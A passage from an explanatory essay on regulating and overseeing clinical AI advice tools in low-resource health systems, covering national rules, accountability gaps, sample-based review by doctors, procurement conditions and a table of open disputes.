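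Binding rules in Africa and Asia vary widely. According to WHO, China forbids generative AI to produce "false and harmful" information and requires protection for the data that people enter. The content rule is general and doesn't guarantee safe medical advice. ERNIE Bot suggested an unsuitable or harmful drug in 58% of its consultations with test patients. Abu Dhabi has created formal routes to authorise AI that performs clinical tasks directly (Yesil, 2026, *Abu Dhabi Regulates Autonomous Clinical AI Deployment*), but it is a rich emirate with few of the problems of a rural clinic.

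*Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) reviews policy in Ghana and the African Union and describes an "accountability vacuum". Agyei means that, although some law applies, nobody clearly has the job of testing, monitoring and correcting a clinical AI system. She proposes a framework that assigns these duties, and stresses that the law doesn't yet impose all of them.

### Who checks a tool that its users can't check

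Clinicians with limited diagnostic knowledge are poorly placed to catch a tool's mistakes, as the Nigerian study suggested. Having a doctor supervise every use would solve this but defeat the purpose. In his comment on Vota's article, Zielinski asked how AI would save on staff in that case.

A few doctors could instead check a sample of the advice, as 30 Kenyan doctors did for Penda. If they read 300 randomly chosen answers and find none that is seriously harmful, the true rate of such answers is probably below 1% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). A district could afford to repeat this check each time the supplier changes the model. But reviewers who see only the notes can't tell when the notes themselves are wrong.

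Somebody has to employ the reviewers and have the power to withdraw the tool. WHO notes that regulators in poorer countries already struggle to keep up with medicines, and PATH lists limited local capacity for oversight as a risk. WHO suggests that governments use their purchasing power. A ministry without an AI regulator can still refuse to buy software unless the supplier discloses its training data and accepts outside audits. Purchasing conditions don't cover clinicians who use a free chatbot on their own phones.

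The dispute is also about who sets the standard. *Promise to Practice*, by a working group of universities in global health, warns that without local leadership and better evidence, AI could reinforce the inequities it is supposed to reduce. Local reviewers would help because they know which drugs the local pharmacy stocks.

### What evidence could settle

| Point of dispute | What evidence could show | What depends on values |
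|---|---|---|
| Is the tool better than current care? | Whether clinicians treat unannounced test patients better with it | How much uncertainty to accept while patients wait |
| Does it displace staff? | Whether districts with the tool hire and train fewer clinicians than districts that get it later | How to weigh patients today against patients in twenty years |
| Who should be liable? | How often patients are harmed, and whether strict rules drive suppliers away | Who ought to pay when nobody was careless |
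| Who should check it? | Whether sample reviews catch dangerous errors in time | Whether a clinic may use a tool that no local authority has approved |

Most of this evidence would be cheap to gather compared with a trial that measures deaths. The displacement question is the most neglected, although it could be answered with payroll records that ministries already keep. A programme that introduces a tool district by district, in random order, could compare districts with and without it at little extra cost.

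Some people would still disagree even if all the results were in. Suppose a tool clearly reduces treatment failures in rural clinics, but rich countries reject it because nobody can explain its answers. Someone who shares the Tony Blair Institute's view would allow it, since refusing would leave patients worse off. Someone who follows Farmer might object that accepting it concedes that these patients will never have what others have. This objection is strongest if accepting the tool makes governments less willing to provide doctors, which could be checked in payroll records. If it doesn't, the objection is about the message that a lower standard sends, and the patients may be best able to say how much that matters to them.
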